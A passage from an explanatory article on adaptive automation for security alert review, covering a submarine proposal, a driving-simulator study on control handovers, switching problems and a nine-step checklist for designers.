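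When workload is high, the software would handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only one highlighted step of its reasoning. It would estimate the danger of a cyberattack separately, mainly from whether outside communications are active, and refer more alerts to the sailor when that danger is high. If the submarine can communicate, the software could also pass difficult cases to experts on shore.

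Nobody has tested the proposal. Its central claim is that such records predict how well people review alerts, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. They also say the rules need calibrating. The idea is attractive for workplaces where the surroundings largely determine workload. It looks weaker for an office security desk, where two reviewers in the same room with the same number of alerts may be in very different states.

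### The risks of switching

When control switches between a person and automation, the direction of the switch can matter as much as its timing. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people steer a simulated car and change a CD at set moments while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one condition, people drove and the automation took over the steering when they looked away. In another, the automation steered and handed control back when they looked away. Drivers kept closer to the middle of the lane in the first condition than when they steered throughout, and rated their workload lowest. The largest errors were bigger in the second condition than in the first.

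Car makers have a reason to use something like the second arrangement, because losing the automation discourages drivers from ignoring the road. But this arrangement returns control when the driver is least prepared for it. The experiment also makes the first arrangement look better than it is, because there was no other traffic and the automation never failed.

The equivalent mistake at the alert desk would be to send every case to a reviewer as a penalty for having stopped checking. It would be safer to keep the software's limits in place and bring in a second person.

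Switching can also cause problems. Support that lowers the load can turn itself off, which raises the load and turns the support on again. A gap between the two triggers reduces this. For example, the software might start deciding cases when three are unfinished and stop only when the queue is empty. Each switch can also raise workload for up to half a minute, and some people do not notice the switch, so the screen should always show whether the person or the software is deciding each case.

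Measurement errors cause wrong switches as well. Aricò and colleagues' software told the easy and hard exercises apart with about 75% accuracy during calibration, and it averaged the signal over 30 seconds to avoid constant switching. Averaging delays each switch, which is serious when only one minute is available for a case, though harmless when there are 10.

Conklin and colleagues worry most about complacency, because the software makes more decisions when the person has the least attention to question them. They would save every decision the software makes alone for a later audit, and regularly send some of those cases to the sailor as well. They also warn that an attacker could influence the volume of alerts, although their estimate of the sailor's capacity includes that volume. The queue-length rule has the same weakness, since a flood of false alerts would switch the desk to automatic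 decisions.

### A checklist for designers

1. Find the shortest plausible time from the first cue to harm, and subtract the time the software needs to raise an alert.
2. Time careful reviews by typical staff, including cases in which the software is wrong, and record how much the times vary.
3. Count the cases in the busiest hour and in a plausible emergency.
4. Calculate the share that will finish late, and decide beforehand what share is acceptable.
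5. If it is too high, reduce the alerts, add reviewers or drop expired cases before adding anything to the screen.
6. Set the default for late cases separately for each kind of action, from the cost of a wrong action and the cost of delay.
7. If work will shift with load, choose a trigger that an attacker can't easily control, and test the switch in both directions.
8. Run timed trials at the busiest rate with planted errors, and count both the late decisions and the wrong ones.
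9. Once the system is in use, audit a sample of the cases that no person reviewed, and repeat the calculation whenever the alerts, the software or the staffing changes.
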